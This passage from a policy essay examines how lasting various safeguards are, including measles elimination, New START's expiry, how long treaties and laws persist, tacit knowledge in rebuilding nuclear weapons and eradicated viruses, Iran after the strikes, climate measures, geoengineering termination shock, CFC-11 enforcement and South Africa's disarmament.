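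The same mechanism can also raise vaccination, because an outbreak makes the danger visible again. In Alberta, one of the worst-affected Canadian provinces, vaccinations from March 2025 were 50 per cent higher than a year earlier, and by November cases had fallen more than 90 per cent from their peak. Mexico reports that it has given more than 40.9 million doses and raised coverage to 90 per cent, which is still below both thresholds.

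To regain its measles elimination status, the United States has to submit a plan and then show that it has been free of the virus for 12 months. The vaccine still works and clinics still know how to give it, so this barrier can be repaired, unlike many others. Thirteen people have already died of measles in the United States since the start of 2025.

### New START after its term ended

New START, signed in 2010, limited the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia. Each country could deploy at most 1,550 warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, and inspectors from each side could visit the other's bases. The treaty was to last ten years from February 2011 and could be extended once, by five years, according to *FACTBOX* (2026) from the Russian state news agency TASS. The two governments extended it in 2021, and the term ended on 5 February 2026.

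The treaty's protections ended at different times. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, as the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) explains. In August 2022 Russia told the United States that it was closing its sites to inspectors, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation altogether and also halted the required exchanges of data. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) dates the end of inspections to 2023, although the last one took place about three years earlier.

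Both governments said they continued to observe the numerical limits. If so, the limits held for almost six years after inspections stopped. Outsiders could still count silos and submarines by satellite, but not the warheads inside each missile, so they were less likely to notice a breach.

Russia had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump did not commit himself, and said he wanted a new agreement that included China, which has refused to take part. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, but neither government appears to have published one. When the six months were up, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that the two countries were not discussing the subject.

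On 19 November 2026 the leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date for it and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). More than nine months after the treaty ended, nothing had replaced its limits or inspections.

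What has happened to the weapons is less clear. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that nuclear-armed states had 4,012 warheads deployed in January 2026, about 100 more than a year earlier. That increase came before the treaty expired, and much of it reflects a reassessment of how many warheads Russia had already deployed. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the United States had about 1,770 warheads deployed in February 2026. That number is compatible with the treaty's limit of 1,550, because the treaty counted each bomber as a single warhead and did not cover short-range weapons.

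Neither estimate can show what the end of the treaty has changed, and later estimates will be less certain. Analysts used to check their figures against the declarations the treaty required, but Kristensen and Korda note that its expiry removed that source. A build-up could now go further before the public learned of it.

The United States and Russia can each deploy more warheads without making new ones, because New START capped the weapons on missiles and bombers but did not require either side to destroy the warheads it removed. The United States has about 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile and keeps most of them in storage. Russia could in theory load hundreds more onto missiles it already deploys, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026).

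The physical changes that the United States made to comply are also modest. The navy sealed four of the 24 missile tubes on each Ohio-class ballistic missile submarine and often loaded its missiles with fewer warheads than they can carry (TWZ, *What the sunset of key U.S.-Russia nuclear deal could mean*, 2026). The air force converted some B-52 bombers to carry only conventional weapons, and it estimated that restoring their nuclear role would cost only $4.5 million (Albon, *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million*, 2024).

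The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which publishes Kristensen and Korda's estimates, expects both countries' deployments to rise in the coming years. Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear-armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals* (2026) reports that a Russian increase would come mainly from new missiles that carry more warheads each. The United States could put more warheads on existing missiles or reuse empty launchers. These are forecasts, and either government may hold back because of the expense or the other's likely reaction. Without the treaty, though, each has to decide with less information about the other.

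### How long treaties and laws survive

Measles elimination and New START are both barriers that failed. Any kind of protection would look fragile if judged only by its failures, and barriers look less fragile when the count also includes those that have lasted.

The legal scholar Laurence Helfer, in *Exiting Treaties* (2005), counted about 1,500 withdrawals from some 5,400 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004. That is fewer than one exit for every three treaties over six decades, although many treaties have dozens of members. In some of these exits, states left old labour conventions when they joined newer versions. Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas, in *Hello, goodbye* (2019), found about 200 withdrawals from 493 intergovernmental organisations since 1945. States were more likely to leave when their preferences had diverged from those of other members. Nationalism, the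 usual explanation for recent exits, was not the main driver.

These counts are good evidence that governments seldom leave treaties formally, but only weak evidence that treaties keep working. They would not include New START as a loss, because it expired without either country withdrawing. A state can also remain a member while breaking the rules.

Domestic policies allow a better test. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff studied close referendums, using a method called regression discontinuity design. A proposal that wins 50.5 per cent of the vote probably resembles one that wins 49.5 per cent in most respects, except that the first becomes law. If narrow winners and narrow losers differ decades later, the vote itself is the likely reason. Comparing popular laws with unpopular ones would be of little use, because a popular law might have lasted anyway or passed a few years later.

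Freitas-Groff traced more than 800 state policies that US voters have narrowly passed or rejected in referendums since 1900. Passing made a policy more than 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or 100 years later. He found similar persistence in data on state legislation, the US Congress and referendums in other countries.

The figure is a difference between two groups, but it is easy to misread as a survival rate. If, for example, 30 per cent of the narrowly rejected policies had been passed later and were in force after 40 years, an effect of 40 percentage points would mean that 70 per cent of the narrowly approved ones were in force.

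Rejected proposals sometimes return. In *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023) applied the same method to local votes on preserving land. Towns where a proposal narrowly failed later held, on average, about 0.5 more such referendums than towns where one narrowly passed. But Freitas-Groff's results suggest that supporters of state policies often fail to reverse a defeat even within a century.

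Safeguards rarely begin with a close vote, and the result may not fully apply to measures with broad support. Freitas-Groff estimated with a simulation that the effect after 100 years would be about a quarter smaller for policies with more than 55 per cent support, because those would be more likely to pass eventually even if they failed at first, not because they would be easier to repeal.

He also found that policies persisted less when they affected more people directly or received more news coverage before the election. One reading is that a policy survives partly because people stop thinking about it. If so, politicians' loss of interest may help preserve a rule that continues by default, even though it harms a vaccination programme that needs money and willing parents every year.

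Maintained gains are therefore not always fragile. Many laws last for generations without anyone having to win the argument again. But a law can remain in force while the protection it provides weakens. Vaccination coverage can fall in a state that keeps its school vaccination law, and a study of repeals would still count that law as a success in each year of the decline.

The same evidence suggests that if a legislature repeals a safeguard by a narrow vote, the repeal may also last for decades.

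## Knowledge that survives disarmament and eradication

When New START ended, the United States and Russia already had spare warheads in storage. To rearm, a state that has destroyed its weapons would have to make new ones, and how long that takes depends partly on what its people still know how to do.

### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can write down and copy, such as an equation, a blueprint or a computer program. Once enough libraries and computers hold copies, nobody can realistically destroy them all. Tacit knowledge is skill that people cannot fully put into words. In their 1995 newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi give the example of riding a bicycle, which most people can do but few could explain exactly.

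Small gaps in practical knowledge can hold up a large project. Iranian engineers had the materials and information they needed to build centrifuges, but many of the machines destroyed themselves. The engineers found that technicians had assembled the parts with bare hands, leaving traces of sweat that were enough to unbalance a rotor. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, estimates that they probably lost weeks of work to this problem. Once they had found the cause, they could write down the remedy as a short instruction to wear gloves.

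Other skills end up in equipment. Dennis writes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013) that the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, at first worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands". Manufacturers later built the method into machines, and laboratory staff now need training only on the machine. A task that takes years of apprenticeship today may therefore take much less skill in twenty years, even if nobody tries to spread the knowledge.

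### Rebuild time

Rebuild time is how long it takes to restore a removed hazard after someone decides to do so. It excludes the years before that decision, so a country with a two-year rebuild time for a weapon might never rebuild it.

Rebuild time depends on materials and equipment as well as know-how. A state can work on all of these at once, so rebuilding a weapons programme takes about as long as the slowest task. Suppose a disarmed state would need four years to produce new bomb material and two years to relearn how to design a weapon. Its rebuild time is about four years, and would still be four if its last designers retired and relearning took three years instead. But if the state had kept its old bomb material, design would be the slowest task, and the designers' retirement would lengthen the rebuild time from two years to three.

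The same reasoning applies when a barrier falls. If a government leaves a treaty that bans a weapon, other countries have as long to respond as that government needs to make the weapon. If it already has the weapon in storage, they have almost no time.

### The argument that nuclear weapons could be uninvented

People often say that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented, because the knowledge of how to make them will always exist. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, challenged this. Their argument has four steps:

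1. Designing and making nuclear weapons takes tacit as well as explicit knowledge.
2. People gain tacit knowledge only through practice, either alongside somebody who already has it or by their own trial and error.
3. If all design and production stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, the skilled people would retire and die without successors.
4. A state that wanted the weapons again would then have to reinvent them to some extent, because copying old documents would not be enough.

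In the version of their study in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie and Spinardi compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction because it would slow a disarmed state's efforts to rearm. Despite the word "uninvention", they did not claim that such a state could never rearm. If rearming took long enough, intelligence agencies might discover the effort before it succeeded.

#### Los Alamos

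The history of the first atomic bombs supports the first step. In 1943 many physicists thought they already knew most of what they needed to build one. The physicist Eugene Wigner warned a colleague not to join Los Alamos, the laboratory that would design the bombs, because the job would be easy once somebody had produced the fissile material. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000. Much of the staff's work was on practical problems in metallurgy, explosives and electronics that the physicists had underestimated.

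This is good evidence that understanding nuclear physics was not enough. It is weaker evidence that the missing knowledge was tacit, because some of it could have been explicit knowledge from other fields, such as metallurgy. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this. They think the historical record points to tacit skill, but note that historians had not examined the record with the role of tacit knowledge in mind.

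#### What weapons designers said

By the late 1980s, the American nuclear weapons laboratories had spent more than forty years writing down what they knew. Their computer models of nuclear explosions had up to a million lines of code. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and former laboratory staff and asked whether these records and models had made personal judgement unnecessary.

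The designers said that the models left out some of the physics, so a designer had to know which results to trust. They considered a prediction of an explosion's energy "pretty good" if the measured value was within 25 per cent of it. New designers needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained, and they learned mostly by working under senior colleagues. One interviewee had tried to write everything down in a classified textbook but gave up. The United States had only about fifty good designers at the time, by one estimate, and had never had more than about eighty.

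Production also depended on designers' judgement. Parts arrived with small scratches, and testing or discarding every one would have cost too much. Factories therefore reported the flaws to the laboratories and asked designers to decide whether each one mattered. Designers at Lawrence Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, handled 150 to 200 of these requests a month for each weapon system.

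Many of these witnesses opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and it helped their case to say that computers could not replace experience. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the few laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgement, and neither did the computing specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs. This is a reasonable reply, but nearly all the interviewees had worked on compact, highly refined weapons, in which small errors matter a great deal. They knew less about how much skill a simple weapon needs.

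#### Later national programmes

If written information were enough to build a nuclear bomb, countries that obtained it should have built their first bombs much faster than the United States did. The table uses dates from MacKenzie and Spinardi.

| | Programme began | First test | Years taken | Close contact with earlier designers | Tried to copy an earlier design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
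| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No evidence of it |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No | No evidence of it |

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist and spy at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of an American bomb. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, asked for 70 people but needed many times that number. He later said that his team still had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments.

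Britain had both documents and experience to draw on when it built its atomic bomb. More than twenty members of its wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos, and some of them wrote a manual from memory so that Britain could avoid repeating the work. But none had seen every part of the project, and they could know what a finished component looked like without knowing how to make it. Planners in 1944 expected atomic research of all kinds to need fewer than 400 staff. By 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of these worked on weapons. The bomb they tested was still not an exact copy of the American one.

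The years in the table are hard to interpret because each country also had to produce its own bomb material, which may have taken longer than the design. The countries also differed in money and urgency. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore decline to say how long design alone takes.

Pakistan may offer a cleaner test. American officials said that China had given it a proven bomb design, and according to press reports cited by Dennis, China also supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. Pakistan's engineers reportedly still needed several years to make the design work. If these reports are right, a shortage of material cannot explain the whole delay. But they rely on unnamed officials and on people with their own reasons for talking, so they are weak evidence.

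Some of the historical evidence counts against the argument. The first tests of every foreign programme seem to have succeeded, mostly without help from experienced designers, so people can evidently re-create the necessary skills with enough time and staff. Livermore had access to all of Los Alamos's written data when it opened in 1952, and Dennis treats the failure of its first two tests as a sign of missing skill. But its staff were trying a new kind of design, so the failures may show only that the design was bad.

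The step from atomic to hydrogen bombs also seems to have depended less on tacit knowledge. It took the United States seven years, but the Soviet Union four, Britain five and China three, though France took eight. Designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that they trusted their calculations more for the fusion part of a weapon than for the fission part. A long pause in design would therefore delay a state's first atomic bomb more than its later step to a hydrogen bomb.

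### Objections to uninvention

A state or terrorist group might not need an advanced weapon. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that a small group with stolen bomb material could make a crude weapon. Edward Teller, also a Los Alamos veteran, dismissed the idea of a secret bomb built in a garage as a myth. In an analysis he later put his name to, Taylor still considered a terrorist bomb possible but placed more emphasis on the range of specialists it would require. MacKenzie and Spinardi know of nobody who has tried a low-skill route, but they accept that it cannot be ruled out. Their argument therefore gives little reassurance about stolen material and makes guarding it more important.

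A second objection is that much of what early programmes had to work out for themselves can now be bought. By the 1990s a buyer could get computers as fast as those the American laboratories had used in the early 1970s, along with commercial versions of some of the laboratories' programs. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that Iraq bought a great deal of equipment and searched the scientific literature thoroughly, yet its programme, which seems to have begun in the mid-1970s, had not produced a bomb by 1991. They blame a shortage of skilled people in particular. However, Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 also contributed to the delay by pushing Iraq towards a harder way of producing bomb material.

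Civil industry is a more serious problem for the argument. A country that has given up nuclear weapons but runs nuclear power stations still employs people who handle uranium and plutonium and calculate how neutrons behave in them. Conventional arms makers and mining firms employ explosives experts. These people lack a weapon designer's experience, but they would start far ahead of the physicists of 1943. They can also learn abroad. Carrigan found that almost every successful nuclear state sent some of its first scientists to foreign laboratories, often as part of an energy programme, and brought them home. By 2003 Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites.

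People also cannot forget that nuclear weapons work, as MacKenzie and Spinardi fully concede. In the early 1940s governments did not know whether a bomb was possible, and the Americans pursued several approaches at once in case some failed. After Hiroshima, other countries knew that it was possible, and an official American history published in 1945 revealed which materials had worked. Soviet planners could therefore safely concentrate on one of those materials first.

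Even allowing for these objections, stopping design work would lengthen the rebuild time, but probably not beyond what the first programmes needed. The countries in the table took between three and nine years, including the time to produce bomb material, and most began without experienced designers. If a rich country with a nuclear industry rearmed in 2080, there is no obvious reason it would take much longer. A few extra years could still matter a great deal if other governments used them to respond.

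### Skills lost while the weapons remain

No established nuclear power has disarmed yet, so nobody has observed a complete loss of design skill. The closest evidence comes from laboratories that kept their weapons but stopped testing them.

The United States first suspended nuclear tests from 1958 to 1961. Some senior designers left, and younger staff came to trust computer models more. One former designer recalled people who "start[ed] to believe the codes are absolutely true". After testing resumed, an underground test showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how ageing affected some weapons.

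The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons again in 1992. In 1993, Los Alamos brought together 22 leading current and former staff to discuss its future. Several feared that designers without test experience would be too willing to approve new or altered weapons. One participant suggested that, if the laboratories could not test, the country should consider giving up its ability to design and certify weapons altogether, and according to MacKenzie and Spinardi, the record shows no dissent.

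The laboratories instead tried to replace what testing had provided. Gusterson (2005) describes weapons scientists training a new generation through simulation and studying test data from the 1950s and 1960s that had been left in filing cabinets. Even a new glue in an old weapon could worry them. Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, and his colleague Christopher Henke offer a different view in *Repairing credibility* (2012). They describe the end of testing as a challenge to the scientists' authority, which the laboratories rebuilt around computing and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. On this account, weapons knowledge can change form as well as decay. An institution with money and a continuing mission can find new ways to train people and to convince others that their judgement is sound.

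Production skills have proved easier to lose. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the government no longer knew how to make Fogbank, a material it needed to refurbish one of its warheads. Factories had made it in the 1980s but kept few records of the process, and nearly all the experienced staff had left. Relearning the process delayed the refurbishment by about a year. This supports the claim that unused skills disappear within a generation, but it also suggests that a well-funded organisation can recover a single lost skill fairly quickly.

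A nuclear arsenal therefore needs maintenance, much as a vaccination programme does. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that a weapons complex "won't endure by itself", because governments have to keep funding laboratories, training recruits and refurbishing warheads. Disarmament lasts longer if a country also lets this whole system decay. Ritchie describes irreversibility as a spectrum, based on how costly and difficult it would be to rearm. It runs from a state that dismantles its warheads but keeps the components to one that gives up its means of production as well, and he would extend it to include limits on civil nuclear plants. He accepts that nothing can guarantee permanent disarmament, since a state that made rearmament a national priority would probably succeed eventually.

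### Iran after the strikes of 2025 and 2026

Ritchie also separates a state's capacity to rearm (the people, materials and equipment it would need) from its intent (a political decision to use them). Events in Iran show why this distinction matters.

Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, estimated that shortly before the American strikes Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. Business Standard's *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear sites hit in US strikes* (2026) calls 60 per cent a short technical step from the 90 per cent used in weapons. If Iran enriched the stockpile further, it would have enough for about ten warheads, by the rule of thumb of 25 kilograms of weapons uranium per warhead. Iran says its programme is peaceful.

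The United States and Israel began attacking Iran again on 28 February 2026. About three weeks later, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said the strikes had set the nuclear programme back considerably but that "a lot has survived". According to CBS News' *U.N. nuclear watchdog chief says "a lot has survived" of Iran's nuclear* (2026), he thought Iran still had the knowledge and industry to rebuild its enrichment plants and that military action alone could not remove these capabilities.

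That judgement concerns capacity, and the available evidence suggests no intent to rebuild. Grossi said in the same interview that the IAEA had seen no major activity to rebuild enrichment before the attacks of 2026. Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, told the Senate that Iran had made no effort to do so since the previous June. According to NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026), Grossi told the UN Security Council on 27 October 2026 that the agency had still not identified any repair or reconstruction at the damaged facilities.

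Sixteen months without visible rebuilding could have several explanations. Iran's leaders may have decided not to rebuild, or they may be waiting until they no longer expect new strikes, which President Trump has repeatedly said he is considering. They may also be working elsewhere. Grossi's statement covers only the damaged facilities, and inspectors cannot enter most of the country's nuclear sites. In June 2026 he cited a framework agreement that the United States and Iran had signed and said that inspections of the bombed sites were "going to happen" (Euronews, *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'*, 2026), but they had not taken place four months later.

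The IAEA also cannot say where the enriched uranium is or whether enrichment has stopped. A Bulgarian news report, Fakti's *IAEA* (2026), adds that Iran has refused repeated requests to visit an enrichment site near Isfahan that it announced just before the strikes of June 2025. Without this information, nobody outside Iran can estimate its rebuild time well. Iran could skip most of the enrichment work if the uranium is intact and accessible, but would have to start from a much earlier stage if it is buried under rubble or lost. Grossi told CBS News that he was "very skeptical" of attempts to express the setback in days or months.

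The case supports the view that bombing buildings leaves most of the know-how in place. Iran's engineers had spent decades learning to build and run centrifuges, partly through mistakes such as the one with the gloves. Other governments have also tried to attack this knowledge, but a programme with many trained people can continue after losing some of them. Dennis wrote in 2013 about reported efforts to target Iran's leading nuclear scientists, and Grossi still considered the knowledge intact in 2026.

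Some of Iran's capacity may have survived the strikes even though no rebuilding is visible, but surviving capacity would not show that Iran has decided to build a bomb. The reduction in risk from the strikes could last for decades if Iran does not decide to build one, or end within a few years if it does.

### Making an eradicated virus again

Explicit knowledge also limits what eradication can achieve. In 2018 a team led by the Canadian virologist David Evans published a description of how it had made horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox is related to smallpox but is not known to cause serious disease in people, and the team presented the work as a step towards a better vaccine. Critics worried that the work also showed somebody could re-create smallpox.

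Destroying the last smallpox samples would therefore not remove the virus permanently, because scientists published its genetic sequence in the 1990s and nobody can withdraw it. Part of the protection that eradication once provided on its own now depends on barriers that work only while people maintain them, such as WHO's restrictions on who may hold smallpox DNA and the checks that many companies make before supplying synthetic DNA. Eradication is still a very large gain because it ended natural infection, and a virus that somebody would have to make deliberately is far less of a threat than one that spreads every day.

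There is disagreement about how much skill such work requires. Evans's team had long experience with this family of viruses, so its success is little evidence of what beginners could do. The history of state weapons programmes suggests that experience matters. Drawing on interviews with former Soviet and American weapons scientists, the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that their skills belonged to teams as much as to individuals. Written procedures often failed at a new site until experienced people had adapted them, and some abilities disappeared when teams dispersed.

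These two pieces of evidence are compatible because the weapons programmes involved many tasks besides obtaining a microbe, and most of the programmes predate modern genetic methods. Skills lost in the 1990s may also matter less now if equipment and commercial services have replaced them, as happened with DNA copying, and AI systems might further reduce the need for tacit knowledge. Biological rebuild times are therefore likely to shorten as techniques improve, even for hazards that no one is trying to restore. For example, a estimate from 2000 of how long a laboratory would need to re-create smallpox would be a poor guide today.

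### Knowledge that protects

Protective knowledge, or know-how that helps people prevent harm, persists by the same routes as dangerous knowledge. Once researchers publish a vaccine's design, no later government can erase it, and it survives cuts in health spending. The knowledge that a vaccine is possible also lasts, and encourages others to look for a better one.

Tacit knowledge can also decay when success against a disease removes the opportunity to practise. Some young doctors have never seen a case of measles, and factories that stop making a smallpox vaccine may lose the staff who knew how to produce it reliably, even though the instructions remain on file.

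The same people may hold both protective and dangerous knowledge. A weapons designer who knows how to build a warhead may also be the best person to judge whether an old one is still safe to store. Losing designers' skills makes rearmament slower, but if it happens while thousands of warheads remain, it also makes an accident harder to prevent.

Protective measures also have something like a rebuild time. Suppose a country keeps a vaccine's design but closes its only factory. If reopening the factory and training new staff would take eighteen months, an outbreak that spreads in three months would be over, or out of control, long before the first dose arrived. Keeping a small factory running would cost money every year, but it would also give new workers somewhere to learn.

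## Climate, ozone and South Africa: gains of more than one type

A vaccination programme lapses without money, but the vaccine's design survives the budget cut. Most gains mix the three types like this, and deciding which type a gain belongs to does not settle how long it will last. It is more useful to treat the types as three questions about any gain:

- What was destroyed?
- What must be kept up?
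- What would it take to rebuild?

The answer can be "nothing". A carbon tax, for example, destroys nothing.

### Four kinds of climate gain

In climate policy, the hazard is the carbon dioxide in the air and the fuel that people may still burn. The table applies the three questions to four kinds of gain.

| | What was destroyed? | What must be kept up? | What would it take to rebuild the hazard? |
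|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide removed and stored | Some of the stock in the air | Very little for rock, fire protection for forests | A leak, a fire or new emissions |
| Emissions avoided | Nothing | Whatever keeps people from burning the fuel | Burning the fuel later |
| Policies that can be repealed | Nothing | Political support and enforcement | A vote |
| Cheap clean technology | Nothing | Factories, and equipment that wears out | A reason to go back to fossil fuels |

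Removing carbon dioxide from the air comes closest to hazard removal. *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (2024) estimates that people remove about 2.2 billion tonnes a year, nearly all of it by planting and managing forests. Newer methods, such as machines that filter the air, account for only about 1.3 million tonnes.

How long carbon removal lasts depends on where the carbon is stored. In a trial in Iceland, engineers dissolved carbon dioxide in water and pumped it into volcanic rock, where more than 95 per cent of it turned into minerals within two years. Forests store carbon much less securely, because both natural and planted trees can burn. Canada's wildfires in 2023 released about 2.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, more than people remove worldwide in a year, though most of it came from natural forest, some of which will grow back.

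The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that the solar panels, wind turbines, nuclear plants, electric cars and heat pumps installed since 2019 prevent about 2.6 billion tonnes of emissions a year, or 7 per cent of the world total. Warming depends mainly on how much carbon dioxide people have emitted in total, because much of it stays in the air for centuries. The best estimate of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is 0.45 °C for every trillion tonnes. Ten years of avoiding 2.6 billion tonnes would therefore prevent about 0.012 °C of warming:

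26 billion × 0.45 ÷ 1,000 billion ≈ 0.012

This assumes that nobody burns the saved fuel later. Suppose a mine holds 3,000 tonnes of coal and its owner normally sells 100 tonnes a year. A carbon tax cuts sales to 80 tonnes a year for ten years, and then the government repeals it. Sales return to 100 tonnes, but the repeal alone does not undo the saving of 200 tonnes. Whether the saving lasts depends on when the mine closes. If the owner keeps digging until the coal runs out, the mine lasts 32 years instead of 30, and the tax has only delayed those emissions. If solar power puts the mine out of business in year 25, the 200 tonnes stay in the ground.

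Because the world has far more coal than people are likely to burn, much of the coal left in the ground now may never be used. Oil that is cheap to extract is more likely to be burned eventually. Delaying its use still has some value, because it postpones warming and gives clean technology more time to improve.

A policy can end quickly while its effects continue. In July 2025 the US Congress voted that a tax credit of up to $7,500 for buyers of new electric cars would end on 30 September that year, seven years ahead of schedule. The cars that people had already bought with the credit still run on electricity.

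Protective knowledge includes knowing how to make clean technology cheaply. According to the International Renewable Energy Agency, the average cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by about 90 per cent between 2010 and 2024. Germany's subsidies helped start this decline by giving manufacturers a large market, and panels did not become expensive again when Germany cut the subsidies. Panels still wear out after a few decades, and a government can block new ones with tariffs or planning rules, but no single government can erase what manufacturers around the world know about making them cheaply.

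This knowledge also affects how long the other gains last. People will always know how to burn coal, so they could return to it, but they have less reason to if solar power costs less.

### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight into space. In the most studied proposal, aircraft would release sulphur dioxide in the stratosphere, where it forms tiny reflective droplets. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo put about 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide there and cooled the planet by roughly half a degree for a year or two.

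The droplets fall out of the stratosphere within a couple of years, so the aircraft would have to keep replacing them. If a programme that had been offsetting 1 °C of warming stopped, the carbon dioxide would remain, and most of that warming would return within a decade or two because the land and the upper ocean respond quickly to extra sunlight. If 0.8 °C returned in the first ten years, the rebound alone would be about three times as fast as today's warming of roughly 0.27 °C a decade. Farmers and wildlife would have much less time to adapt than if the same warming had arrived gradually.

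In 2013 the climate scientist Andy Jones and his colleagues compared how 11 climate models responded when geoengineering stopped. Carbon dioxide in the models rose by 1 per cent a year for 50 years while a dimmer sun cancelled the warming. The modellers then restored normal sunlight. In all the models temperatures rose rapidly, rainfall increased and sea ice shrank.

This makes solar geoengineering an extreme case of barrier maintenance, because the danger can grow while the barrier is still working. If people keep emitting greenhouse gases, the droplets have to offset more warming each year, so a failure after fifty years would do much more harm than a failure after five.

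Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (2018) that a sudden and lasting stop is less likely than many people assume. Operators would have some months to resume before temperatures rose much, and they could keep spare aircraft. Several countries might be able to take over, and all would have a strong reason to. A government could also end the programme safely by reducing it over decades. These are good reasons to think the barrier could survive an accident or an attack, but they depend on somebody remaining able and willing to run it until carbon dioxide levels have fallen, which could take more than a century. Removing carbon dioxide from the air would shorten that period.

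### The return of CFC-11

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers used to make insulating foam. It destroys ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. Under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, countries agreed to stop producing CFC-11, and by 2010 the ban covered developing countries too. Reported production was close to zero.

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again. The amount in the air was still falling, but since 2012 it had fallen only about half as fast as before. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 per cent. They thought that leaks from old foam and refrigerators were unlikely to explain the increase on their own.

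Global averages could not show where the CFC-11 came from. Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019) used measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where concentrations spiked when the wind blew from certain directions. By modelling the winds, they traced an increase in emissions of about 7,000 tonnes a year, about half of the global rise, to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They could not locate the rest because few stations were close enough to other possible sources.

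Meanwhile the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam makers, and 18 companies in ten provinces said they used CFC-11. Some added that it was cheaper and worked better than the legal alternatives. Chinese authorities inspected factories and closed illegal production sites. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to about 52,000 tonnes a year, and emissions from eastern China returned to roughly their level before 2013.

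The timing suggests that exposure of the breach and enforcement caused the fall in emissions, although atmospheric measurements cannot prove why a factory stopped. Monitoring revealed the breach, but officials had to act. The repair was also incomplete, because the breach had lasted more than five years before scientists reported it and much of the new CFC-11 went into foam that will leak for decades.

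The ozone treaty removed only part of the hazard. Countries closed the factories but left the existing foam in buildings, and they still have to pay for monitoring and inspections. Some manufacturers rebuilt quickly because the chemistry is simple and they had a financial reason to do so. A cheaper substitute would reduce that incentive, even in places that no station can monitor.

### South Africa's bombs and uranium

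South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Arsenal and Missile Types* lists six bombs designed for delivery by aircraft. President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme in 1989 and ordered the weapons' destruction in February 1990. South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, but de Klerk did not tell parliament about the bombs until 1993.

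South Africa destroyed much more than its bombs. *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2011) describes how engineers destroyed most of the design documents, dismantled the enrichment plants and sent specialised presses to other industries. South Africa had also dug two deep shafts in the Kalahari Desert for nuclear tests. It showed IAEA inspectors that the shafts were still usable, then filled them with sand, scrap metal and concrete.

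No international inspector watched the engineers take the bombs apart. A South African university auditor oversaw the work, mostly through random checks, and the IAEA later had to reconstruct it from production records, leftover parts and the uranium itself. The IAEA concluded in 1993 that South Africa had declared its highly enriched uranium satisfactorily, then spent years measuring small amounts in thousands of waste drums. Because inspectors started from what the plant had produced, they could look for missing material as well as check the material they were shown. Destroying records had made rearmament more difficult, but the missing documents also made disarmament harder to verify.

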